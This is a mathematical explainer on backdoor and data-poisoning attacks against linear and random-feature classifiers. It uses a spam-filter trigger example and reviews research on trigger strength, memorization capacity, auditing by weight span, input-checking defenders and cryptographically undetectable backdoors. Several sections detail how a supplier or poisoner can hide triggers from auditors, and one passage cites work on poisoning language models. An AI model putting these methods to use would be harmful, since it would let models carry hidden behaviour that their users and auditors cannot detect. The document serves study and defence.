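With ten copies in each of the fifty emails, the weight is only about 1.0. Ten copies at that weight already give the poisoned emails a score of about 6, so the model has hardly any errors left to learn from. Spam with a single "feldspar" then gets through only 6% of the time. Features that can take fractional values, such as pixel brightness, also allow a weaker trigger. The weight is 4.9 at a = 0.1, peaks at about 10.5 near a = 0.3, and falls to 6.0 at a = 1.

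Flynn and colleagues prove that this happens in general for models with many features. In their setting, the inputs of the two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker takes a share φ of the training set from the negative class, adds αv to each input and switches the label to positive, where v is a unit vector and α is the training strength. The trigger's strength at test time is fixed.

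The backdoor's effect depends on the trigger alignment v·w, which is the shift in score per unit of trigger. For squared error, if v is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the expected alignment approaches

Aα / (B + Dα²)

as the numbers of features and examples grow together, with

- A = qφG(1 + 2q(1 − φ)H)
- B = 1 + qH
- D = qφG(1 + q(1 − φ)H)
- G = vᵀ(λI + qΣ)⁻¹v and H = μᵀ(λI + qΣ)⁻¹μ

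The number q lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when there are many more training examples than features. It does not depend on α.

The alignment grows in proportion to α when α is small, because the poisoned inputs become easier to tell apart from ordinary ones, and falls as 1/α when α is large, because a small weight is then enough to give the poisoned inputs the right score. It peaks at α = √(B/D). For small φ, the peak alignment is proportional to √φ, so an attacker who always chooses the best strength loses half the alignment when the share of poison falls to a quarter of its original value.

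For example, suppose the class means are four standard deviations apart, 5% of the training data is poisoned, there is plenty of data and almost no regularization, and the trigger direction has variance 1. If the trigger has strength 6 at test time, the attack success rate is 27% when the training strength is 1, peaks at 84% when it is 4.6, and falls to 25% when it is 20.

The trigger's direction enters the formula only through G, and the alignment grows with G at every training strength. G is largest in the direction of least variance, which explains their result about that direction. In the example, reducing the variance along the trigger from 1 to 0.25 raises the alignment at training strength 1 from 0.08 to 0.29. In the spam filter, this would correspond to choosing a trigger word that appears in less of the ordinary spam.

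For logistic regression, Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak exists and that the alignment then falls at least as fast as (log α)/α. Logistic regression on two classes of CIFAR-10 closely followed their predicted curves. ResNet-18, a neural network, also showed a peak when they trained it with a 2×2 patch in the corner of the image.

They also report that clean accuracy rises with the training strength, but for squared error they prove only that the weights align better with the difference between the classes. Their step from alignment to accuracy ignores the variance that the trigger weight adds to clean scores. This is reasonable for their CIFAR-10 data, where that variance was tiny. But in the example with class means four standard deviations apart, clean accuracy falls from 97.7% without poison to 96.2% at the peak, and recovers only when the trigger gets even stronger.

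### The earlier argument from overlap

Wang and colleagues derived their 2023 result on the direction of least variance from an argument that does not require a linear model. They bound the poisoned model's error on clean inputs by two terms. The first is the model's error on the poisoned training distribution, which shrinks as the training set grows. The second measures how much clean data lies far out in the direction of the trigger, where it might be mistaken for triggered data. A similar bound holds for triggered inputs.

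An attack counts as successful if the model's errors on clean and on triggered inputs both shrink as fast as an unpoisoned model's error on clean inputs. For normally distributed data, the overlap shrinks roughly like e^(−c·s²/σ²), where s is the length of the trigger, σ² is the variance along it and c is a constant. If the unpoisoned model's error shrinks like a power of n, the number of training examples, then s² must grow in proportion to σ² ln n. Going from 10,000 examples to a million therefore requires a trigger only about 22% longer.

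In this theory, a longer trigger is always better, whereas Flynn and colleagues found a peak. The results differ because Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time. A longer trigger then needs less weight, but it also multiplies that weight by a greater length. Their result also assumes that the share of poisoned data stays fixed as the training set grows, and they leave open what happens when that share shrinks towards zero.

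### How trigger strength must grow as the share of poison shrinks

Seddik and Seddik address this open case for models trained on squared error. They also use the same trigger strength in training and at test time. In their notation, π is the share of one class that the attacker poisons. For simplicity, α now denotes the trigger strength after whitening, measured in standard deviations.

In a linear model, a small amount of poisoned data produces a weight along the trigger proportional to πα, where π reflects the number of poisoned examples and α is how far the trigger displaces each one. The trigger displaces a test input by the same α, so it shifts the input's score in proportion to πα². To keep that shift constant as π falls, α must grow as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong.

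The second model has the squared term (β/2)(u·x)². If the direction u responds strongly to the trigger, then u·x is about α on a triggered input and its square is about α². Least squares fits β as it would the coefficient of any other feature, so β is proportional to π times the size of the feature, or πα². The triggered input then multiplies β by α², which makes the shift proportional to πα⁴. To keep the shift the same as π shrinks, α only has to grow as π^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong.

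These proportions hold only while the shift is small. As π goes to zero and α grows to compensate, the attack success rate of the linear model approaches

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πα²/(πα² + 2))

where S is the distance from a class mean to the boundary after whitening, so that clean accuracy is Φ(S). With the squared term, the last fraction becomes πα⁴/(πα⁴ + 4). Neither model can exceed a success rate of Φ((1 + S²)/S) in this limit, however strong the trigger. For S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93% and the ceiling is 98.5%. The table gives the trigger strength that these formulas require for a success rate of 90%.

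| Share of the class poisoned | Linear model | With the squared term |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

The share of poison matters in the linear results but not in the one-word formula, because their clean data differ. Seddik and Seddik assume that clean inputs vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so each additional clean example helps to hold the trigger weight down. In the one-word formula, the trigger "feldspar" never occurs in ordinary mail, so only the penalty holds its weight down.

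*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of its training corpus. Seddik and Seddik want to explain this finding, but a π^(−1/4) law does not quite produce it. If the corpus grows ten-thousandfold and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the trigger must still become ten times as strong. The one-word formula does give a constant count if the trigger never appears in clean data and the penalty does not grow with the data. But the formula is only for logistic regression and does not explain how language models learn.

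### What the single neuron leaves out

The squared term is a stand-in for feature learning, in which a neural network adjusts its internal features to the data. In the main theory, however, Seddik and Seddik set the direction u by hand. When they trained u by gradient descent as well, the response was 95% of the maximum at α = 4 and 64% at α = 16. Their analysis suggests that this is enough, since the squared term dominates once the response exceeds about π^(1/4) of the maximum, or 32% for 1% poison. But they used 10% poison in this check, so it is weak evidence about whether training would find the direction at 0.01%.

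The theory also assumes unlimited training data, normal distributions and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. The experiments relax these assumptions less than they appear to. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the 10,000 training points were drawn from normal distributions with means and covariances estimated from the images. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4, which confirms the algebra on finite samples but does not test it on real images. The poison shares ranged from 1% to 36%, well above the shares at which the two laws differ greatly.

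On MNIST, the linear model reached 85% clean accuracy and the model with the squared term reached 97%, although the theory predicts nearly the same accuracy for both. The models must therefore differ in something besides their ability to detect the trigger, and that difference may explain part of the large gap in attack success. The synthetic data give a fairer comparison because both models reached 93% clean accuracy. With 1% poison and a trigger of strength 5, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with the squared term and 33% without it.

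The trigger strengths in the image experiments also depend on the choice of trigger. Seddik and Seddik placed it along the direction in which the data vary most, to simulate a stealthy attacker. By their formula, this direction requires the strongest trigger, so a poisoner who chose a low-variance direction would need a much weaker one in either model.

They also trained ordinary neural networks, either keeping the internal features nearly frozen or letting them change. The networks with changing features needed a weaker trigger at every share of poison they tested. This supports the claim that feature learning makes poisoning easier, but not the exponent of −1/4, which depends on the feature growing as the square of the trigger strength. By the same reasoning, a feature that grew as the cube would give −1/6.

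## When unused directions and spread-out triggers leave single weights looking normal

The inequality between trigger and covariance limits the excess weight vector as a whole. It justifies looking for heavy weights on individual rare words only if the trigger is short and the words are independent. An attacker who uses a long trigger or related words can satisfy the inequality without putting a heavy weight on any rare word. An attacker who finds a direction that ordinary data never use can add weight along it without changing clean scores at all.

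### Many small changes

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 real-valued features, such as pixel brightnesses, and weights with an average absolute value of 0.01. Someone raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each feature then adds 0.1 times the absolute value of its weight to the score, so the score rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, more than the 6 the spammer needed.

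*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) shows that a linear model with enough inputs has adversarial examples even if nobody has tampered with it. When each feature can change by at most a fixed amount, the largest possible shift in the model's output still grows in proportion to the number of features.

The pattern of changes has to match the signs of the weights. If the weights follow a bell curve and someone picks the signs of the 10,000 changes at random, the shift is typically about 0.13 instead of 10. Excess weight distinguishes a planted trigger from one that an attacker merely finds. In a found trigger, the honest weights supply the shift and the excess weight is zero. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. An attacker who wants an adversarial example searches for a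 similar input, while one who plants a backdoor searches for a model with similar outputs.

A supplier can plant a long trigger by choosing a random pattern of plus and minus signs, then adding 0.006 to each weight where the pattern has a plus and subtracting 0.006 where it has a minus. Moving each of the 10,000 features by 0.1 along the same pattern then shifts the score by an extra 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.006 = 6. A model without the planted pattern would hardly react to the same change. No single weight would look unusual, and although the standard deviation of the weights rises from 0.0125 to 0.0139, an auditor could notice this only by knowing what spread to expect.

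This is consistent with the inequality. With M = 6 and τ² = 0.01, the trigger must have a whitened length of at least M/τ = 60. If there are 10,000 independent features and the trigger moves each by 0.6 standard deviations, its whitened length is 0.6 × √10,000 = 60. With a million features, moving each by 0.06 standard deviations would be enough. Ordinary inputs often show any one of these changes, but almost never all of them in the chosen pattern.

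A planted trigger helps an attacker who never sees the finished weights, because the pattern is fixed before training. A supplier who has the weights can compute a trigger from them without planting one. So an auditor's proof that a model has no excess weight does not show that the model resists long triggers.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time, but researchers have disputed the role it gives to dimension. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data, regardless of the number of dimensions. In its toy problem, the images have only two features, and infinitely many lines separate the two classes.

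For example, suppose the classes sit at a = 1 and a = −1, and the second feature b is always zero. The scores a and a + 10b give every image the same label. But the first score's boundary is 1 away from each class, while the second's is only about 0.1 away, because a small change in b has a large effect on the second score. The weight of 10 on b is excess weight along a direction where the data never vary.

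According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), small adversarial changes are possible when |w·x| is much smaller than the length of w. This condition fits both accounts, because high dimension makes it likely for a weight vector pointing in a random direction, and a tilted boundary produces it in two dimensions. The cause in neural networks is still unresolved. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) consistently found adversarial examples easier to construct as the input dimension rose, but could not say whether the geometry of the data or the network architecture was responsible.

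### Two common words that rarely occur apart

Suppose "terms" and "conditions" each occur in 10% of emails, and each occurs without the other in only one email in 10,000. A supplier gives "terms" an excess weight of +6 and "conditions" an excess weight of −6. The two weights cancel in an email with both words and have no effect in an email with neither. The trigger is "terms" without "conditions", which adds 6 to the score.

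The clean scores change by 6, up or down, in 0.02% of emails, so the mean-square change is 36 × 0.0002 = 0.0072, within the limit of 0.01. An auditor who treated the words as independent would calculate 2 × 36 × 0.09 = 6.5 and conclude that these weights would ruin the filter.

The two words have variance 0.09 each and covariance 0.0999 − 0.01 = 0.0899. Adding "terms" to an email is therefore a change with a squared whitened length of about 5,000, above the 3,600 that the inequality requires. For an unrelated word with the same frequency, the squared length would be 11. The value for "terms" is so much larger because emails rarely contain one of the two words without the other, even though neither word is rare.

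We can restate the original claim so that it covers this case. Because d·t ≥ M, the excess d must have a length of at least M/‖t‖. Dividing dᵀΣd ≤ τ² by the squared length of d shows that

variance along the excess ≤ τ²‖t‖²/M²

A trigger that adds k words has ‖t‖² = k, so for M = 6 and τ² = 0.01 the limit is k/3,600, or 0.00028 for a single word. The variance is 0.0001 along both "feldspar" and the direction "terms minus conditions". It is still true that a short trigger needs excess weight in a low-variance direction, which matches the earlier finding that poisoners do best along the direction of least variance. For the trigger that moved 10,000 features by 0.1 each, ‖t‖² is 100 and the limit is 0.028. Each of those features had exactly that variance, so in this case the claim no longer singles out an unusual direction.

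A poisoner can produce the paired weights too. Suppose the fifty poisoned emails contain "terms" but not "conditions", and thousands of ordinary emails contain both. The ordinary emails keep the sum of the two weights close to what it would be without poisoning, so the learner can raise one weight only by lowering the other. The L2 penalty applies to both changes, which has the same effect as halving the number of poisoned emails. The excess weights are about +5.3 and −5.3, the same size as the earlier result for 25 emails.

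Weights of this size would still stand out in a sorted list, even on common words. The supplier can avoid that by using thirty pairs of words with weights of +0.2 and −0.2. The trigger is then thirty common words without their usual partners, and it again shifts the score by 6. If the pairs are unrelated to each other and occur apart as rarely as "terms" and "conditions", the mean-square change in clean scores is 0.00024. Each pair could occur apart in up to one email in 120 before the change reached 0.01.

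To find this trigger, an auditor has to examine combinations of words, and there are about 50 million pairs. In a sample of 10,000 clean emails, only about two contain one word of a pair like "terms" and "conditions" without the other. Large opposite weights on related words don't prove tampering, because weakly regularized, untampered models often have them too. When two words nearly always occur together, the data barely constrain how the weight is divided between them.

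### Memorization capacity

If "terms" and "conditions" never occurred apart, the paired weights would leave every ordinary score exactly unchanged. Manoj and Blum measure how much room a model has for such additions with a quantity they call memorization capacity, which depends on the kind of model, the distribution of ordinary data and the true labelling rule.

The memorization capacity of a kind of model is the largest number of sets of inputs it can memorize on top of the true rule. The sets must be non-empty and have no inputs in common. For every way of assigning one of the two labels to each set, some model of that kind must give the inputs in each set their assigned label and still agree with the true rule on ordinary data with probability 1. Ordinary inputs must therefore fall into these sets with probability zero, since the sets' labels can change without affecting ordinary data.

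For linear classifiers, suppose there are D features but the ordinary data fill only s dimensions. Then D − s directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, are perpendicular to the data and to each other. Let w* be the honest weights and K the largest absolute score of any ordinary input. Trigger i adds ηvᵢ to the input, and the attacker wants it to produce label bᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The attacker uses the weights

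w = w* + (2K/η)(b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …)

An ordinary input x has no component along any vᵢ, so its score remains w*·x. With trigger j, the score becomes w*·x + 2Kbⱼ. Since w*·x lies between −K and K, the added term determines the sign, so the label is bⱼ. This works for every choice of labels, so the capacity is at least D − s.

Suppose 300 of the filter's 10,000 words never occur in ordinary mail, and another 50 pairs of words only occur together. At least 350 dimensions are then unused, and an attacker can plant 350 separate triggers, each with its own label. An unused direction can also involve many inputs at once. If images with 10,000 pixels fill only 9,000 dimensions, a typical unit vector in the other 1,000 has an entry of about 0.01 in size for each pixel. Adding an excess weight of length 1 along that direction changes each weight by about 0.01 and leaves every ordinary score unchanged.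 A trigger of length 6 along the same direction changes each pixel by about 0.06 and shifts the score by 6.

The random triggers mentioned earlier work because, when the data fill only s of D dimensions, a random direction of length 1 has a component of length only about √(s/D) in the space the data fill. With s = 100 and D = 10,000, this is about 0.1, so about 99% of the squared length lies in unused dimensions. In Manoj and Blum's theorem, a random trigger works once D is larger than s by a factor that grows with log s and with 1/γ², where γ is the distance between the data and the honest boundary.

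They also prove that a poisoning attack can succeed by their definition only if the capacity is above zero. The capacity is zero, for example, when ordinary data fill a D-dimensional convex region, every small ball inside it has positive probability, and triggered inputs must stay inside it. If two linear classifiers disagree somewhere inside this region, they disagree on a wedge of positive volume, and ordinary data sometimes fall into it. So a classifier that always agrees with the unpoisoned one on ordinary data must also agree with it on triggered inputs.

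More flexible models can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole space. For example, a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 that can switch labels up to ten times can learn a rule with two switches and still memorize at least four extra points.

The zero-capacity result offers limited reassurance because it treats a region that ordinary data rarely reach the same as any other. If one email in 10,000 contains "feldspar", that dimension counts as used, and the attacker cannot meet a definition that requires success at every error tolerance, however small. But a real spammer would accept one more error in 10,000 emails. The inequality with τ² measures this added error, whereas the capacity depends only on whether it is exactly zero.

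Manoj and Blum prove another result that helps a defender. Suppose the best linear classifier keeps all ordinary data at least γ from its boundary. Weights of length 1/γ can then give every ordinary input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. To fit the poisoned data equally well, the learner must give some spam email a score of at most −1 and its triggered version a score of at least 1. The trigger η must therefore add at least 2 to the score, which requires weights of length at least 2/‖η‖.

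For a trigger no longer than γ, the weight vector's length is at least 2/γ, twice what clean data require. A learner who caps the length at 1/γ cannot fit the poisoned examples and has reason to suspect the training set. So even when the excess weight is spread over thousands of features, the length of the whole vector can reveal a short trigger. But the learner has to know γ, and real data often have no boundary that separates them perfectly.

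### One poisoned example

Peinemann and colleagues prove that an attacker can install such a backdoor in a linear classifier by adding one training example. The attacker draws a random direction and submits a point of length L along it, labelled +1. The learner minimizes the objective given earlier, where C multiplies the errors of examples that score less than 1 on the correct side. Let R be the length of the longest ordinary input, n the number of training examples, and κ a bound on the cosine between the random direction and any of those examples. κ is small in high dimensions.

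At the minimum, the weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, and no input has a coefficient larger than C in size. Suppose the poisoned point still scored less than 1. Its coefficient would then be exactly C, so it would add C·L² to its own score, and the other examples together could take away at most C·nκRL. If the difference between these is 1 or more, the score is at least 1 after all, which contradicts the assumption. The attack is therefore certain to install the backdoor if

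L > ½(nκR + √(n²κ²R² + 4/C))

Ordinary scores lie between −B and B. At test time, the attacker adds B times the poisoned point to the input. This raises the score by at least B, so the score of every ordinary input becomes non-negative.

The poisoned image may need to be very long. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels, a random direction has a cosine below 0.15 with all of them about 97% of the time. The formula then requires a poisoned image at least 150 times as long as the longest ordinary one. It assumes the worst case, in which every ordinary example counteracts the poisoned one as much as possible.

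Much shorter points were enough in the experiments. On Spambase, a collection of emails described by 57 features, Peinemann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on about 2,000 emails and one poisoned point. The classifier gave every triggered email the attacker's label, although neither the poisoned point nor the trigger was longer than the longest ordinary email. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was about four times as long as the longest ordinary image. The researchers did not examine whether a defender could spot the poisoned point in the training data.

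If the attacker knows an unused direction, κ is zero and the condition becomes L > 1/√C. The penalty on the weights splits into two parts, because the squared length of a sum of perpendicular vectors is the sum of their squared lengths. The learner therefore solves two independent problems. One involves only the clean data and has the same solution as before. The other involves only the poisoned point and gives an excess weight of 1/L along the unused direction.

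This explains why the poisoned and clean models behave identically on ordinary inputs. To check the theorem, Peinemann and colleagues added a feature that was zero in all clean data and put the poison there. The two models' predictions on 100 test inputs matched to two decimal places.

Because the excess is 1/L, a longer poisoned point also leaves a smaller trace in the weights. With C = 1 and L = 10, the excess has length 0.1. Spread over 10,000 features, it adds about 0.001 per weight, a tenth of the average weight in the earlier example. However, the attacker then needs a longer trigger at test time, since a shift of 6 takes a trigger of length 60, or about 0.6 per feature.

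### Comparing the weights with the span of clean data

An excess in an unused direction has no effect on clean scores, but an auditor can still look for it in the weights. If training starts from zero, each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and an L2 penalty only scales the weights down. The final weights therefore lie in the span of the training inputs (the set of all their weighted sums), so training on clean data alone cannot produce a component outside the span of that data.

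For single words, this means a word that never occurs in the training data must have a weight of exactly zero. It also means two words that always occur together must have equal weights. If "terms" and "conditions" appear together in every email that contains either, honest training from zero cannot give them weights of +6 and −6.

The general test is to project the suspect weights onto the span of clean data and examine the remainder. For a clean model, the remainder is zero, apart from rounding. If a poisoner used one trigger, the remainder points along the part of the trigger that lies outside the span. This gives the auditor both evidence of tampering and a working trigger, even if the trigger involves thousands of features.

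Random initialization weakens the test. Many training programs start from small random weights, and without a penalty, gradient descent never changes their component outside the span. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.01 and 1,000 dimensions are unused, a model with no planted trigger has a remainder of length about 0.316, with a standard deviation of about 0.007 between training runs. A planted component of length 0.1 raises the length to about 0.332, little more than two standard deviations above normal. The auditor also has to know how the supplier initialized the weights.

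The random component left in an honestly trained model's weights, outside the span of the training data, can act as a trigger even though no one planted it. Moving an input 19 units along this component, or about 0.19 per feature if there are 10,000 features, shifts the score by 6. An L2 penalty reduces this problem by shrinking the component at every training step. In a linear model, training to the minimum with this penalty removes the component completely, but stopping early leaves some of it.

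Too little clean data causes false alarms. Suppose the supplier trained on 100,000 emails and the auditor has 2,000. A word that occurs in one email in 10,000 appeared about ten times in training and may have a legitimate weight, but there is an 82% chance that it appears in none of the auditor's emails. Those 2,000 emails also span at most 2,000 of the 10,000 dimensions, so much of a legitimate weight vector may lie outside their span. Using the supplier's full training set doesn't solve this, because it also covers the directions of any poisoned emails. The auditor needs clean data that cover every direction the clean part of the training data covered.

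Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, can take the weights out of the span because it rescales each feature's update separately. Even with Adam, words that never occur keep their initial weights. A supplier who sets the weights directly can also avoid the test by choosing a direction in which ordinary data vary very little. The auditor then has no exact zero to check and must judge how much weight is too much for that direction.

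### How dimension limits a defender who checks inputs

Another defence is to judge each input as it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this in a game between an attacker and a defender. They do not ask the defender to detect a backdoor from the weights alone, because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that this can be impossible.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier.
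2. Chance draws one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier of the same kind. It must give the trigger a different label from the honest one, but may disagree with the honest one on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

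The defender sees the complete classifier and can draw as many ordinary inputs as needed. Here the trigger is one whole input, not a change that works on any email.

The trigger must be drawn at random after the attacker has committed to the honest classifier. If the attacker knew the trigger from the start, they could use classifiers that label exactly one input positive. The honest classifier could label the trigger positive, and the backdoored classifier could label some other random input positive. In both cases the defender would see a classifier together with the one input it labels positive, and could only guess whether the classifier was backdoored.

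The defender's chance of success depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a kind of classifier can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with D features and a constant term, it is D + 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender fails with a probability proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50% failure rate of guessing.

Their defender draws a small sample of ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect classifier and uses them to predict the label of the input being checked. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote contradicts the suspect classifier's label for that input, the defender reports a trigger. This works because a small sample probably contains no inputs on which the suspect and honest classifiers disagree, so most of the predictions are the same as if the honest classifier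 had labeled the samples.

A filter with 20 features has a VC dimension of 21. If ε is one email in 10,000 and the defender uses samples of 2,000 emails, each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an email on which the classifiers disagree. The prediction method errs on at most about 1% of inputs. With enough votes, the failure rate is provably at most about 2% for honest inputs and 4% for triggers, or 3% overall. In general, the overall bound is 15 times the VC dimension times ε. The table shows how small ε must be for this bound to guarantee 95% success.

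| Features | VC dimension | Largest permitted disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 1 email in 6,300 |
| 57 (as in Spambase) | 58 | 1 in 17,400 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 1 in 3 million |

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that any kind of classifier that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. This includes linear classifiers, though the numbers are less favourable.

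A better proof could improve the factor of 15 but not the dependence on dimension. Suppose the distribution consists of 10,000 emails with one word each, plus an empty email. A linear filter can give these 10,001 emails any combination of labels, since each word's weight determines the label of one email and the constant determines the label of the empty one. If the honest labels are random, the attacker can flip the trigger's label by changing one weight from, say, +2 to −2. Only one email in 10,001 changes its label and the new weight looks like all the others, so the defender has no evidence of the change.

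The inequality between trigger and covariance gives a similar limit for scores instead of labels. If we count the constant as an extra feature that always equals 1 and replace the covariances with average products of features, the squared whitened length of an ordinary email averages D + 1, provided the data fill every dimension. With M = 6 and τ² = 0.01, a trigger needs a squared length of at least 3,600. With 20 features, the average is 21. Because squared length is never negative, at most 0.6% of ordinary emails can reach 3,600, so hardly any can serve as the trigger. With 10,000 features, the average is 10,001, and a typical ordinary email meets the minimum length.

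The defender in this game never has to find a trigger in the weights, so its success does not help an auditor who must approve a filter before any suspicious email arrives. Because the game draws triggers at random from ordinary mail, it also excludes attacks that use unused directions, such as a spammer choosing "feldspar" because the word never appears in ordinary mail.

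## When the attacker supplies the features

So far, the auditor has known what the features are. A supplier who designs them could add a feature that is the product of two words, but an auditor who read its definition would notice. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can disguise the features much better. Every feature looks like a random function of the input and the weights come from honest training, yet the supplier can reverse the label of nearly any input.

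### A linear layer on random features

A linear classifier separates its inputs with a flat boundary, which is too simple for many tasks. One remedy is to compute many random functions of the input and train a linear classifier on those. In random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007, each feature has the form

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and b is a random number between 0 and 1. The supplier draws m such features once and never changes them. Training sets only the weights in

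s(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

The score is linear in the features but not in x. With enough features, the model behaves like one that labels an input by its similarity to the training examples. For two inputs a distance r apart, the random features have a correlation of e^(−2π²r²), so similarity fades quickly with distance. Suppose such a spam filter records each word as 0.05 when present. The features of two emails then have a correlation of 0.95 if the emails differ in one word and 0.007 if they differ in 100.

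This model has no weight for "feldspar". Adding the word shifts g·x by a different random amount in each feature. The effect of that shift on each cosine depends on the rest of the email, so the same word can raise one email's score and lower another's.

The weights that an auditor can read belong to the cosines, and no cosine is a rare feature, since each has a value between −1 and 1 for every email. Its average is near zero and its variance is about ½ if the emails are varied enough. Comparing the weights with those of honest reference models doesn't help much either, because each honest supplier draws different features, so the seventeenth weight in one model doesn't correspond to the seventeenth weight in another.

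### The theorem and its assumptions

In Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, the supplier runs the prescribed training procedure on the client's data and tampers only with the random draw of the vectors g. The secret key is a vector k with as many entries as the input, and adding k to an input reverses its label. The backdoor is white-box undetectable, even if the auditor also has the training data.

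The guarantee depends on a problem called continuous learning with errors. Someone receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of d standard normal numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. The task is to decide which of two processes produced them:

- z is random and has nothing to do with y.
- z is the fractional part of γ(y·u) + e, where u is a hidden direction of length 1, γ is a known number of at least 2√d, and e is a small random error.

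The error keeps y and the hidden direction from determining z exactly. When it is present, an efficient method for telling the two processes apart would also solve problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption standards on that belief.

A related, equally hard problem involves only the vectors y. Some vectors are normally distributed. Others look normal in every direction except a hidden one, along which they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. With d = 100 and γ = 20, the layers are 1/20 of a standard deviation apart. The share of vectors in each layer still follows a bell curve, so the variance along the hidden direction is almost exactly 1, and the covariance matrix does not reveal that direction.

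The proof that the backdoor is undetectable starts from the fact that anyone given a set of vectors can use them as features and train the top layer honestly. The resulting model is honest if the vectors are ordinary and backdoored if they are layered. A test that could tell the two models apart could therefore tell the two kinds of vector apart, which would solve the lattice problems. The argument works for any efficient way of training the top layer, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

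The label reversal also assumes that the score of each input is not too close to zero, because the key reverses each feature only approximately. Goldwasser and colleagues note that if only some inputs satisfy this, the backdoor still works on those.

### The step that fails

For every feature, g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding half a turn to a cosine's argument reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the feature is 0.81. If the key adds 7.5, the feature becomes −0.81. All the features change sign together, so the score does too. An email with a score of −1.2 moves up by 2.4 to 1.2, and one with a score of −3 moves up by 6 to 3.

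A fixed shift w·η, the same for every input, was the starting point of the argument about single weights. Here the shift is −2s(x), so it is different for each email. (If the model also has a constant, the key leaves the constant alone, and the label changes only when the features contribute more to the score than the constant does.)

The next step fails more seriously. The inequality between trigger and covariance depended on the assumption that an honest model does not respond to the trigger, so the excess weight had to supply the whole shift M. Here the top layer has exactly the weights that honest training gives on these features, so its excess weight is zero and the honest weights supply the whole shift.

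The change in the features is large enough to satisfy the inequality, but its size doesn't help the auditor. With 10,000 features, the key produces a change with a squared whitened length of about 40,000 on average, well above the 3,600 in the earlier example. But replacing one email with an unrelated one produces about half that, 20,000. Each reversed feature still lies between −1 and 1, so no single value looks odd.

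### How much the key adds

The theorem lets the supplier choose how many raw inputs the key changes. For any constant c, the key changes at most d^(1/c) of the d inputs and has length 2d^(1/(2c)). With 10,000 inputs and c = 2, it changes up to 100 of them and has length 20.

A shorter key is also protected by an easier problem. In the proof, the lattice problem has only as many dimensions as the key has nonzero entries, which is the number of inputs the key changes. The theorem describes what happens as that number grows, so it guarantees little for a key that changes only ten or 100 inputs, though the auditor would still not know which inputs to examine.

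Goldwasser and colleagues call these changes small because general arguments about adversarial examples involve changes of length about √d, which is 100 here. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) disagree that the key gives an advantage. They report that someone without the key can efficiently do better than someone with it, and they credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

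The correlation formula makes this plausible. In the example with 0.05 per word, two unrelated emails of 150 words each are about 0.87 apart. The key of length 20 moves an email more than twenty times as far, and no key in the theorem is shorter than 2. With honest features, a random change of length ½ is enough to make the features almost unrelated to their original values. The new score then has a roughly random sign, so an attacker who tries a few such changes will probably find one that reverses the label.

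An honest model of this kind is therefore fragile too. With the key, the supplier still has one fixed vector that works on nearly every input, and has it before training begins. But the attacker must be able to add that vector to the input, and nobody can add fractional amounts of 100 words to an email. The theorem suits inputs such as sensor readings or pixel values better than emails.

Anyone who obtains one input both before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this person can then reverse other inputs. An auditor can also use the key to prove tampering, because the fractional parts of g·k all lie close to one half with the planted features, whereas they would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 with honest features.

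### Other hidden directions

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second result for ReLU features, which have the form max(0, g·x). The model compares the average of the features with a threshold, so every feature has the same weight and an auditor learns nothing from the top layer. The vectors g have slightly more variance along a hidden direction with few nonzero entries. Detecting such a direction is the sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem. Its assumed difficulty comes from the planted clique conjecture that no efficient method can reliably find a small group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a large random network.

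Adding a multiple of the hidden direction raises the average, so this backdoor works only towards the positive label. Here too, the key adds less than it seems to, because the average of untampered ReLU features is already nearly proportional to the length of the input. For an input of length 1, the average is about 0.40, and adding any perpendicular vector of length 2 raises it to 0.89. If the variance along the hidden direction is 2 instead of 1, adding a key of length 2 raises the average to 1.20. Both averages would probably exceed any sensible threshold.

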